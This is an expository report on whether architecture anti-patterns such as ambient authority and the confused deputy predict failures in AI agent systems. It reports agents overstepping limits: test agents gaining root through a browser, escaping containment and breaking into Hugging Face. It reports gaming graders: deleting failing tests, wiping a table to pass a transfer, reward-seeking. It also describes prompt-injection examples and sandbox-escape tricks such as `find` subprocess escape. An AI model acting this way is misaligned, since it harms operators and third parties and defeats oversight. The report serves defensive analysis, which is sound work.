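# Software architecture anti-patterns as predictors of failure in AI agent systems

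## Anti-patterns, agent scaffolds and the failures in question

Software architecture is the way a program is divided into parts and the way those parts depend on one another. An anti-pattern is a recurring design that looks reasonable but causes predictable trouble, and for which a better alternative exists. Engineers have named the most common ones. In an AI agent, a language model runs commands, edits files and sends messages through the software around it. That software also has an architecture, so someone who inspects it before running the agent might hope to use known anti-patterns to predict whether the agent will fail, and how.

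The word "anti-pattern" dates from 1995, when the programmer Andrew Koenig used it in the *Journal of Object-Oriented Programming*. Programmers had just begun to collect "design patterns", solutions that work well for recurring problems. Koenig wanted a word for the opposite, something that "looks superficially like a solution, but isn't one" (quoted in Agile Alliance's glossary entry *AntiPattern*). The 1998 book *AntiPatterns* made the term popular.

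The glossary gives two tests for telling an anti-pattern from ordinary bad practice. The design must look appropriate at first, and there must be a known, repeatable alternative that has been found effective. The first test rules out plain blunders, and the second rules out problems that are simply hard. O'Reilly's *Evolutionary Architecture Pitfalls and Antipatterns*, a book chapter, distinguishes anti-patterns from pitfalls, which also look good but show themselves to be a bad path straight away, whereas the harm from an anti-pattern appears later. The chapter also notes that architects recognize many anti-patterns only in hindsight, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as warnings.

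An architecture smell is a measurable sign in the structure of code that the design may have a problem. A program can count smells, but a person usually has to decide whether there is a real anti-pattern. People make that judgment in an architecture review, which examines a system's design, before or during use, to find structural flaws. Engineers call the review threat modelling when the reviewer is looking for ways to attack the system.

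### God objects, tight coupling and ambient authority

A god object, also called a blob, is one component that holds too many responsibilities, so that most of the system depends on it. SourceMaking's *The Blob* describes a program for a library in which a single class (a unit of code that bundles data with the operations on that data) called LIBRARY sorts the catalogue, searches it, prints items and deletes them. To fix this, a programmer moves the catalogue operations into a CATALOG class and the item operations into an ITEM class. The programmer can then change how items print without editing the search code.

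Classes become overgrown unintentionally as developers extend a working prototype. Each new requirement needs only a few more lines, which are easiest to add to the class that already does everything else. SourceMaking's rule of thumb for spotting such a class is 60 or more attributes and operations. A count that high can be a sign of a fault but doesn't prove one, and SourceMaking accepts a large class that wraps an old system nobody intends to rewrite.

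Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when a change or fault in one quickly forces a change or fault in the other. Suppose a shop's billing program reads prices directly from the stock program's database. This is quick to write and fast to run, but if the stock team renames a column, no invoices go out. If the billing program had requested prices through a fixed interface, the stock team could have rearranged its tables without breaking billing.

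After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow began to develop a theory of accidents based on tight coupling and "interactive complexity", the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can see. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe air traffic control as a system whose designers deliberately reduced coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues add that people still build tightly coupled systems because such systems can often do more, and do it more efficiently.

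The third design gives programs ambient authority, which is permission that a program can use because of where it runs, without naming which permission it uses or for whom. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), compare it to a world that has doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Their real example is Unix, where a program requests a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program is running under. So a word-counting program can also open its user's tax return and private keys, because the user can.

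This is convenient because the user never has to hand anything over. The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the permission to use it. A word counter given only a capability for the letter could read the letter and nothing else.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard account of what goes wrong with ambient authority is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The story, which Hardy called "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and involved a compiler.

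1. Tymshare installed the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so they changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license". This allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.
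4. The company's billing records were in that directory too, in a file called BILL.
5. A user came to know the name BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had the license and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) has since formalized this condition. The compiler had two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, and the system gave it no way to specify which set to use for which file.

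Hardy then asks where the mistake was and shows that it is hard to locate. If the compiler had refused to write into other directories, it would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. The original programmer could not have barred SYSX in particular, because that name did not exist when the code was written, and some people had legitimate access to the directory anyway. Banning the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the output code had been correct and became wrong on the day somebody granted the license. To notice this, the staff would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

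Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using. This handled two authorities, but some applications needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user who wasn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to supply, and there would be no question of whose permission applied.

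### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection into computers, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means that each program gets only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

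Tymshare's compiler violated least privilege because it needed to write to only one file but had permission to write to the whole directory. A license for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, though a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics. Complete mediation is the more instructive case because a system can check every request and still check the wrong party's permissions. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, when it should have checked whether the user could.

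Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of one of the eight principles as a symptom of potential trouble, not as a breach of an absolute rule. They said a reviewer should look again at that part of the design until he or she has accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. Their claim is about where to look, and it leaves open how often a reviewer will find anything there that matters.

### One turn of an agent

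A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found them hard to sort into distinct types. Some follow a fixed sequence of steps while others search a tree of possible steps, and the number of tools ranges from 0 to 37. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of 11 coding agents, extends the comparison to permissions, coordination between agents, and the ways outsiders can add functions.

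A simple cycle underlies all this variety. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or responses. Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, why a test is failing.

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt. This holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model's working text is its context.
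2. The model reads the context and produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that the scaffold carries out. In this case it asks to run the test.
3. The scaffold decides whether the call may go ahead. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), a rejection goes back to the model, while an approved command starts in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what the command can touch.
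4. The scaffold captures whatever the command printed, adds it to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation to the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model answers the user instead of calling a tool. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call adds to the record, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the scaffold also has to manage what stays in the context.

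The scaffold, not the model, opens files and sends emails, and it does so with its own permissions, so the third step is the natural place for a safeguard. Before each tool call runs, per-call authorization checks that the call is allowed with its specific values. For an email, the scaffold checks that message's recipients and attachments rather than relying on a general approval of the email tool.

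Many tools lie outside the scaffold. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools, such as one for searching a company's mail. The scaffold copies the tools' names and descriptions into the context and passes the model's calls to them on to the server.

Stored credentials (passwords, access tokens, keys) are kept on the software side. They may be in the scaffold's settings, in a file on the user's computer or with the MCP server. The model may never see a password, because the software behind the tool supplies it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that, once installed, inherit their user's access to files, credentials and the network. This is ambient authority in the sense Miller and colleagues gave the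 term. The word counter had it too, but it ran the same few lines of code every time, whereas an agent writes each new command based on what it has just read.

### Planted instructions and unintended shortcuts

Agents can read text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the model then treats as an instruction. For example, a bug report on a public website might describe a real bug and then tell any AI assistant to post the contents of the password file in a reply. When a user asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent opens the report, which enters the context as tool output in the fourth step of the cycle. From then on, the report is part of the same text as the user's request.

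Hegelich and colleagues compare the agent to Hardy's compiler. The agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whichever document or tool description it retrieved last. The parallel is good, but the agent is in a worse position. Tymshare's user could supply only a file name, whereas whoever wrote the bug report can ask for anything the agent's tools can do.

A second kind of defence, information-flow control, does not depend on recognising the planted line. It labels data by origin and sensitivity and limits where labelled data may go. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of an early version, a system called ADEPT, which gave each file the highest classification of anything the program had read in making it. An agent's scaffold could label the bug report as coming from a stranger and the password file as secret, and block anything secret from public replies.

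Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and it can happen without any outsider's involvement. An agent whose task is to make a set of tests pass can repair the program, or it can delete the tests that fail. If the only measure of success is the number of failing tests, both approaches get a perfect score. The agent may have had permission to edit the test files, in which case a permission check would not catch the deletion.

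### Three ways to lose a table

Agent failures differ in kind, though people often talk about them as one thing. If a company's customer table disappears overnight and the log shows that the agent's account deleted it, several quite different sequences of events could have produced that log.

In one case, the model asked the scaffold to delete a temporary table, and an ordinary bug in the scaffold's code put the wrong name into the command. In another, an attacker had written an order to delete the table into a support ticket, and the agent read the ticket and obeyed. In a third, engineers had told the agent to get a data transfer to run without errors. Some old rows kept producing errors, so the agent deleted the table, and the transfer then succeeded. The agent chose this harmful method itself, without anyone suggesting it.

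An alignment-relevant failure is a harmful action that an agent chose in pursuit of a goal its operators did not intend, or by means they had not allowed. The botched data transfer counts. The scaffold bug does not, because the model chose something harmless and the code did something else. The support ticket is more debatable. This report excludes it because the goal came from the attacker, though one could say that a model which takes orders from a support ticket has a defect that better training ought to remove. That agent would have left the table alone if no ticket had been malicious, whereas the agent with the data transfer deleted it without any malicious input. Keeping attackers out does not prevent failures of the second kind, so it is useful to reserve the term "alignment-relevant" for them.

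Plain incompetence is harder to classify. An agent that deletes data from the live database because it mistakes it for a test copy may have the right goal. Under the definition above, its mistake counts only if the operators had not allowed it to delete anything in the live database, and operators are often vague about what they allow.

### What a predictor has to do

An anti-pattern predicts failure only if someone can see it beforehand and it distinguishes systems that fail from systems that do not. If nearly every agent runs with its user's full permissions, for example, investigators will find this anti-pattern, known as ambient authority, in nearly every agent that fails, but they would find it just as often in agents that have never caused trouble. An anti-pattern's value as a warning sign depends on how common it is in both groups, which is simple to calculate once the counts are available.

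Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that safety research should compare organisations by calculating accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. Other researchers had described air traffic control and aircraft carriers as tightly coupled systems that nevertheless had few accidents, which would count against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were never tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. They may well be right, but the two groups of experts disagreed about whether the same systems had the dangerous property, and both already knew the safety record. If people can adjust a label once they know the outcome, they can make it fit any outcome, so the reviewer has to apply the label before learning the outcome.

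So there are three questions to put to any incident that someone offers as evidence:

1. Was the anti-pattern present?
2. Was it visible before the event?
3. Would removing it have stopped the event?

Hardy's compiler does well on the first. The license covered a whole directory, and the compiler used it without selecting it. The second gets a qualified yes. The license was known, but the danger came from its combination with old code that had been correct until then, which would have taken a laborious search to find. The third depends on what replaces the flaw. Capabilities would have prevented the loss. A ban on writing to BILL would have too, but it would have left other sensitive files unprotected.

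The missing customer table shows why that third question matters. If the agent only needed to read the table, removing its permission to delete would have saved the table whether the cause was a bug, an attacker or the agent's own choice. In the data transfer, however, the agent may need to change the records it moves. Even if the company had forbidden it to delete the table but let it edit and remove single rows, the agent could still have removed the troublesome customers one row at a time.

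## Three views of why agent systems fail

When an agent deletes a company's customer table, one engineer might ask why it had permission to delete tables, while another asks why it chose to delete that one. A third might doubt that a list of old design mistakes is much help with a system built around a language model.

Writers explain agent failures in three ways. The structural view is that these failures come from old design flaws, which agents exploit faster. The behavioural view is that they come from goals the model learned in training. The third, which might be called the novelty view, is that agents also fail in new ways, so the existing catalogue of anti-patterns covers only some of their failures. Few people hold only one of these views, and OpenAI has argued for two of them in one document.

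### The structural view

Hegelich and colleagues argue that security in agent systems is a property of the architecture and of how permissions combine, not "a behavioral property of individual agents". They say people often mistake old operating-system flaws for new attacks on models. One example is subprocess escape. A scaffold may let an agent run `find`, a program that searches for files, because searching seems harmless, but `find` has an option that runs any other command on each file it finds. Another example is a race between check and use, in which the scaffold checks that a path leads to a permitted folder, but someone swaps in a link to a different folder before the program opens the file. Security engineers knew both tricks long before language models existed, but an agent can try them faster and chain them together.

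The independent security researcher David Mellafe Zuvic (2026) makes a similar argument in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, using payments as an example. An agent might ask to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's, either because of text planted in an email or because somebody tampered with the model so that a trigger phrase produces the request. A check that compares the account number with a list written by the operator would refuse the request in both cases. Mellafe Zuvic therefore focuses on what the software does after the model makes a bad call, rather than on why the model made it. None of the three agent toolkits he audited had such a check on by default.

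The structural argument runs like this:

1. A model acts on the world through software that carries out its tool calls.
2. Some of those calls will be bad, whether because of planted text, a tampered model or a plain mistake, and no amount of training rules them all out.
3. Whether a bad call does damage depends on which permissions the software holds and how they combine.
4. Engineers already know how to find and close most of the damaging combinations.
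5. So the flaw to look for and repair lies in the permissions and their composition, and not in the model.

The third premise also applies to combinations of permissions. Hegelich and colleagues built 12 five-step attacks in which each step looked acceptable on its own. They tested these against a policy that had the task's exact requirements but judged each call without a record of earlier ones, and it missed four. A version that recorded where data had come from and who had handled it stopped all 12. The sample is small and the same team wrote both the attacks and the defence, but the result shows why a reviewer can't simply approve permissions one by one.

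SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a note for security staff, applies this reasoning to the best-known agent incident of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new, and concludes that AI's involvement "doesn't change the fix", which remains least privilege, short-lived credentials, and closer monitoring of machine accounts. Supporters of capabilities have made a similar case since Hardy.

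If the structural view is right, narrowing a model's permissions should reduce the damage it can do. Changing the model but keeping the same permissions should affect how often things go wrong, but not how bad the worst case is. Mellafe Zuvic's figures for 27 models are consistent with the prediction about frequency. When planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the task, cheaper models attempted it about 60% of the time on average, compared with about 19% for flagship models. That is a threefold difference, so a company's choice of model still matters.

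Investigators should also find that most incidents trace back to a known flaw that someone could have identified beforehand. Hegelich and colleagues write that whenever an autonomous agent compromises a target, the decisive failure is architectural. But every intrusion goes through some gap, so no incident could disprove this claim unless a reviewer had identified the gap in advance.

Serious harm in a system that already had least privilege and complete mediation would count against the view. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that one such harm is possible. It describes capabilities for agents that hand work to one another, with permissions that can only shrink as they pass along the chain. This design provably stops an agent from sending data to an outside address it has no permission to use. But the paper also proves that a monitor that ignores both what a message contains and how much the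 agent sends cannot prevent a leak to an outside recipient the agent is permitted to contact. For example, a support agent that may write to customers can put one customer's details in a letter to another. The agent has permission to send the letter, so the leak can be detected only by reading it.

### The behavioural view

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well, usually according to an automatic grader. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with root privileges, which give full control of a machine. It used them to grant itself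 root access and changed the time, and the grader gave it a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July incident.

People who hold the behavioural view generalize from cases like this one:

1. RL strengthens whatever earned reward, whether or not the designers intended it.
2. Some training tasks have loopholes or cannot be done as intended, and at the scale of modern training nobody finds them all.
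3. Across many different tasks, a habit that pays widely is to work out what the grader rewards and pursue that.
4. A model with this habit keeps searching when something blocks it, so the architecture decides only which route it takes.
5. So the cause of the failure is what training taught the model to seek, and closing one route leaves that cause in place.

The first premise has good support. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. A habit can spread even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the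 quality of an action, but a second trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. When the researchers reversed the correlation, that trait became rarer. Probing the environment could spread in the same way if it tends to accompany success.

The third premise is about reward-seeking, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They found that it increased over an OpenAI training run and expect it to be hard to remove. During training, a model that does what its developers intend usually gives the same answers as one that does what the grader rewards. Both then score well, so training can't penalize only the reward-seeking model.

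*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that reward-seeking might take over because thinking about the grader helps on every task, while a task-specific trick helps on only one. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The model is simple, so this is only a hypothesis about real training.

Learned habits may also spread beyond the tasks that produced them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarizes a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that had discovered reward hacks on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated settings. An architecture review of the coding environment would not have revealed this misbehavior.

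The behavioural view has produced some forecasts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours RL will strengthen. The inputs are the odds that the model shows a behaviour before RL and how far that behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. In an equation of this type, the log of the odds rises in proportion to that advantage, or falls if the behaviour scores worse.

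As an invented example, suppose one answer in 100 contains a cheat and the log-odds of cheating rise by 1 every thousand steps. After 5,000 steps, the odds have grown about 148-fold, and roughly 60 answers in 100 contain the cheat. The Beam developers fitted their constant on a single run. They could then predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before RL started. A companion equation predicted reward gains across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

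This counts as prediction because the measurement comes before the outcome. But it works only for behaviours that somebody thought to measure and that the model already shows occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking* includes the same restriction, that training cannot make a trait more common if none of the model's actions display it. Forecasting that a model will cheat more on coding tasks is also very different from forecasting a break-in at another company.

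If the behavioural view is right, two models with different training histories should behave differently in the same scaffold, and an agent that finds one way to cheat blocked should look for another. Removing the tasks that rewarded cheating from the training data should also reduce the cheating. The Decoder reported that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has proposed experiments of this kind, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see what changes. If the behaviour stayed the same, or if blocking a single way to cheat reliably ended it, that would be evidence against the behavioural view.

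Nobody has published such an experiment for the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and that this rarely stopped them, which fits the fourth premise. But they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The evidence linking training to the incident therefore comes from OpenAI's own review of its records.

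### OpenAI's case for both

The agent that changed the time on its post is an equally good example for the structural view. Its browser ran as root, though posting to a website does not require full control of the machine. Least privilege would have stopped the agent, and so would training that had never rewarded such searches. Since either would have prevented the incident, it is more useful to ask which would also prevent the next one, when the agent has a different task and a different weakness to exploit, than to argue over which was the real cause.

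OpenAI draws both lessons. In the security part of its report, it says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. In the alignment part, it blames reward hacking and persistence that led to out-of-bounds methods when tasks were impossible. Its remedies include virtual machines and two independent layers of network isolation for risky workloads, as well as reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during RL.

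One of its measurements doesn't fit either view well. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure that was off limits. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in the production scaffold with the production system prompt (the scaffold's standing instructions to the model). The model's training was the same in both conditions, so its surroundings must have affected how often it attempted a compromise, not only the route it took.

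That does not show that the structural view is right, however, because a system prompt removes no permissions. OpenAI describes its production prompts as encouraging the model to stay within bounds, so they influence which actions the model takes. The published comparison also changes the scaffold and the prompt together, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. An architecture review limited to permissions would miss the prompt, and an account based only on training would not have predicted such a large effect from it.

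OpenAI also has a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run, and it found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Hegelich and colleagues reject model reviewers. In their tests, a small model acting as the reviewer blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of harmless work. The two results are compatible because a larger model may be a better judge, and OpenAI did not include a false alarm rate in its summary of the experiment.

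### The novelty view

Some researchers think that both camps rely too heavily on what engineers already knew. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the query and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler by having it specify whose authority it was using, but a model cannot reliably distinguish whose words it is acting on.

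The broader argument has four steps:

1. The old anti-patterns, and the remedies for them, assume parts that behave the same way each time and keep instructions apart from data.
2. A language model mixes instructions with data, can respond differently to the same request, and connects to other parts through natural language.
3. So agents have some faults that no older program had, and some old remedies no longer work.
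4. The old catalogue therefore predicts only some agent failures, and reviewers need a new one for the rest.

Natural language creates a form of tight coupling that older analysis tools would not detect. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) notes that the names and descriptions of tools are among the main signals models use to choose between them. Rewording a description to make it clearer may therefore change which tool an agent calls, with no code change and no error. This is harder to notice than the failure in the earlier example, where invoices stopped after the stock team renamed a column.

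The same agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. A reviewer therefore has to predict a failure rate, and one successful test run is weak evidence that a design is sound.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) makes the milder claim that agents have all the usual concerns and several more, packed more densely. A single model call involves security, cost, reliability, record-keeping and safety, and the code for each has to meet at that call. This seems like an old problem made worse, and a structural theorist could accept it fairly easily.

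Several groups have begun to write the new catalogues. Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Patterns*, divide an agent into five subsystems and derive 12 patterns for building it. They criticize existing agent patterns for having little connection to established software patterns, but acknowledge that many of the ideas behind their own are not new. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by whether they appear in an agent's reasoning, control flow or actions. This helps someone reading the record of a failed run, but a design reviewer has no such record yet.

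In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) argue that agents differ fundamentally from ordinary deterministic software, and they list 34 types of fault. The two leading root causes in their sample were data in a shape the receiving code did not expect (28.0%) and changes in the external packages a program relies on (21.9%). They interpret both as a clash between a model's variable output and rigid interfaces. That is plausible for badly shaped data, but package changes have long caused trouble in ordinary software too.

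The new catalogues have not yet shown that their smells predict failure. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists nine smells in code that calls language models and provides a program to detect them, which found at least one in 73.55% of the projects examined. Even if every project that later failed had a smell, finding one would raise a project's estimated chance of failure by a factor of only about 1.36 (1 ÷ 0.7355). Particular smells, or large numbers of them, might predict failure better, but someone would have to compare them with later failures to find out. *From Anatomy to Smells*, which examines the instruction files that agents load for particular tasks, says that whether its smells directly affect an agent's performance "remains an open question", and bases its case for them on analogy with other research on models.

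If the novelty view is right, studies of bugs in agent software should find a substantial share with no older counterpart, and the new smells should predict agent failures better than the old ones do. If nearly all agent faults fit existing categories, there would be little need for a new catalogue. The proposed remedies already suggest that they fit. David C argues that models are confusable by nature and recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. David C also applies the established principle of least privilege, passing on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

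### Where the views part

The three views overlap a good deal, but their holders give different answers to four questions.

1. Do anti-patterns predict faults at all? Structural writers assume that known flaws lead to trouble, but they argue mainly from permissions, and god objects and tight coupling play little part in their case. Someone who holds the behavioural view can agree that badly organized code breaks more often and still deny that this has any bearing on what a model seeks. Ordinary software is the place to check, because it has a much longer record of faults.

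2. Do the same anti-patterns recur in agent software? Structural writers say that they do, almost unchanged. On the novelty view, they recur alongside faults that have no ancestor. Researchers can settle much of this by reading source code, without waiting for anything to fail.

3. Does removing an anti-pattern prevent the harm? Here the structural and behavioural views conflict most directly. In the case of the botched data transfer, a structural reviewer would take away the permission to delete tables, and a behavioural critic would expect the agent to go after single rows instead. Who is right depends largely on whether the task itself requires the permission that does the damage.

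4. Would a reviewer see the anti-pattern in time? OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. It adds that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Tymshare's staff had that problem with one compiler and one license. On the novelty view, a reviewer with an old checklist would also be looking for the wrong things. On the behavioural view, the most important evidence is in the training records, which a company that builds an agent on someone else's model will probably never see.

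## Whether anti-patterns predict faults in ordinary software

For ordinary software, a version-control system stores every commit (a saved set of changes to one or more files), and an issue tracker stores bug reports. Researchers can use these records to check whether the files flagged by an anti-pattern detector are the ones developers had to repair. They usually are, but it is much less clear whether anti-patterns give any information beyond what file length provides, or whether anyone could have used them to predict faults in advance.

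### Six anti-patterns in 19 projects

The most detailed evidence about architecture comes from Mo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Anti-patterns*. They studied 15 open-source and four commercial projects, each with 25 to 132 months of history. Their program uses the source code to work out which files depend on which. It also counts co-changes, the number of times developers committed two files together, in the revision history. It then looks for six anti-patterns, all forms of tight coupling.

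| Anti-pattern | What the program looks for | What it reads | Bug fixes per file, compared with other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable Interface | A file with many dependents, many of which often change with it | Code and history | 7.1 times |
| Modularity Violation | Files that often change together although neither depends on the other | Code and history | 6.3 times |
| Crossing | A file with many dependents that also depends on many files, and often changes with both groups | Code and history | 6.0 times |
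| Clique | A group of files that all depend on one another, directly or through other files | Code | 3.2 times |
| Unhealthy Inheritance | A general class that depends on one of its own specialized versions, or other code that depends on both | Code | 2.8 times |
| Package Cycle | Two folders of code that each depend on the other | Code | 2.4 times |

The last column is the median of the 19 project figures that Mo and colleagues report.

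Unstable Interface is based on the idea that a file many others depend on should stay the same, because changing it can force changes elsewhere. The program flags a file if more than 10 of the files that depend on it have each been committed together with it more than twice.

Suppose a shop's software has a file called Price, and 14 other files depend on it. Over two years, developers have committed 12 of those 14 together with Price at least three times each. That is above the threshold of 10, so the program flags Price as an Unstable Interface. It does not flag another file, Currency, even though 40 files depend on it, because nobody has changed Currency since the first week and none of its dependents has changed with it more than twice. With these settings, any file that passes the test on co-changes also passes the test on dependents, so only the change history determines which files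 are flagged.

Mo and colleagues chose the thresholds from experience. When they lowered one of them from 10 to 2, the program flagged hundreds of trivial cases in the Cassandra database.

Of the six anti-patterns, Crossing is the closest to a god object. The file at its centre has more than four dependents and depends on more than four files, and it has often changed together with more than four files in each group. Mo and colleagues reason that a file with so many connections in both directions is unlikely to have a single responsibility. But the rule counts only connections and changes, so it could miss a 5,000-line file that does everything itself and rarely calls other files, and it could flag a short file that only passes requests along.

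Mo and colleagues measured faults by counting the bug-fixing commits that included each file. In Camel, a framework for connecting programs, files in none of the six anti-patterns averaged 0.1 such commits. Files in three averaged 0.9, and files in all six averaged 6.1. Most of the other projects show a similar rise, though in one commercial project the average peaked at 3.7 for files in four anti-patterns and fell to 1.8 for files in six.

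The correlation between the number of anti-patterns and the average number of bug fixes ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on averages. Camel has 11,732 files, but its correlation compares only seven averages, one for each number of anti-patterns from zero to six. Averaging removes the differences between files with the same number of anti-patterns, and those differences make it harder to predict which file will break.

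### Security bugs

Agent failures often involve security, so a link between anti-patterns and security bugs would be more useful than a link with bugs in general. Feng, Kazman and colleagues (2016), in *Towards an Architecture-centric Approach to Security Analysis*, looked for such a link in ten open-source projects, using an earlier version of the same method with four anti-patterns. Few projects label their security bugs, so they trained a classifier on 1,874 short issue summaries from the Chromium browser, 875 of which Chromium's developers had labelled as security issues. In tests on other Chromium summaries, 91% to 93% of those the classifier flagged concerned security. The researchers then used it to label the bugs in projects that had no security labels.

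Across the ten projects, the number of anti-pattern instances and the average number of security bugs had a mean correlation of 0.92, again calculated from group averages. Files in an Unstable Interface had nearly five times as many security bugs as the average file.

The classifier is a weak point. Almost half of the issues in the Chromium sample concerned security, which would be a very high share for an ordinary issue tracker. If only one issue in 20 concerned security, the same error rates would make more than half of the flagged issues false alarms. Some of the correlation would then be with ordinary bugs rather than security issues.

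Three of the projects also recorded CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, which allow a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. The correlation was 0.99 in PHP, 0.78 in the web server Tomcat and 0.69 in Apache's HTTP Server. Feng and colleagues attribute the two lower figures to patchy recording of CVE numbers, which may be right, since PHP records them most carefully.

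Tomcat also offers a plausible example of how an anti-pattern could cause a security bug. Two of its files, ContextConfig and TldConfig, do not depend on each other, but developers had changed them together 31 times, in one case to fix a memory leak. A new developer could not see from the code that a patch to one file probably belongs in the other as well. If the developer patches only one and the project then announces the flaw, an attacker can look for the same flaw in the other.

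### Weaker results for architecture smells

Sultana, Codabux and Williams (2020), in *Examining the Relationship of Code and Architectural Smells with Software Vulnerabilities*, compared 293 classes known to have contained vulnerabilities with about 216,000 others in Tomcat, Android and the web-services framework CXF. They defined a god class as a very complex class that uses data from several other classes and whose methods have little in common. God classes were significantly more common among the vulnerable classes in all three systems. In Tomcat, 36% of the vulnerable classes were god classes.

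They concluded that architecture smells, such as dependency cycles between packages, had no significant relationship with vulnerabilities, but their detailed results are more mixed. In Android, cycles between classes, unhealthy inheritance and classes with very many connections were linked to vulnerabilities. Cycles between packages were not linked to vulnerabilities in any of the three systems.

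The contrast between god classes and architecture smells depends partly on how researchers label them. Sultana and colleagues count the god class as a code smell, but note that other researchers have called it an architecture smell. *The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability* (2026) distinguishes a God Class from a God Component, which has the same fault at the level of a whole component.

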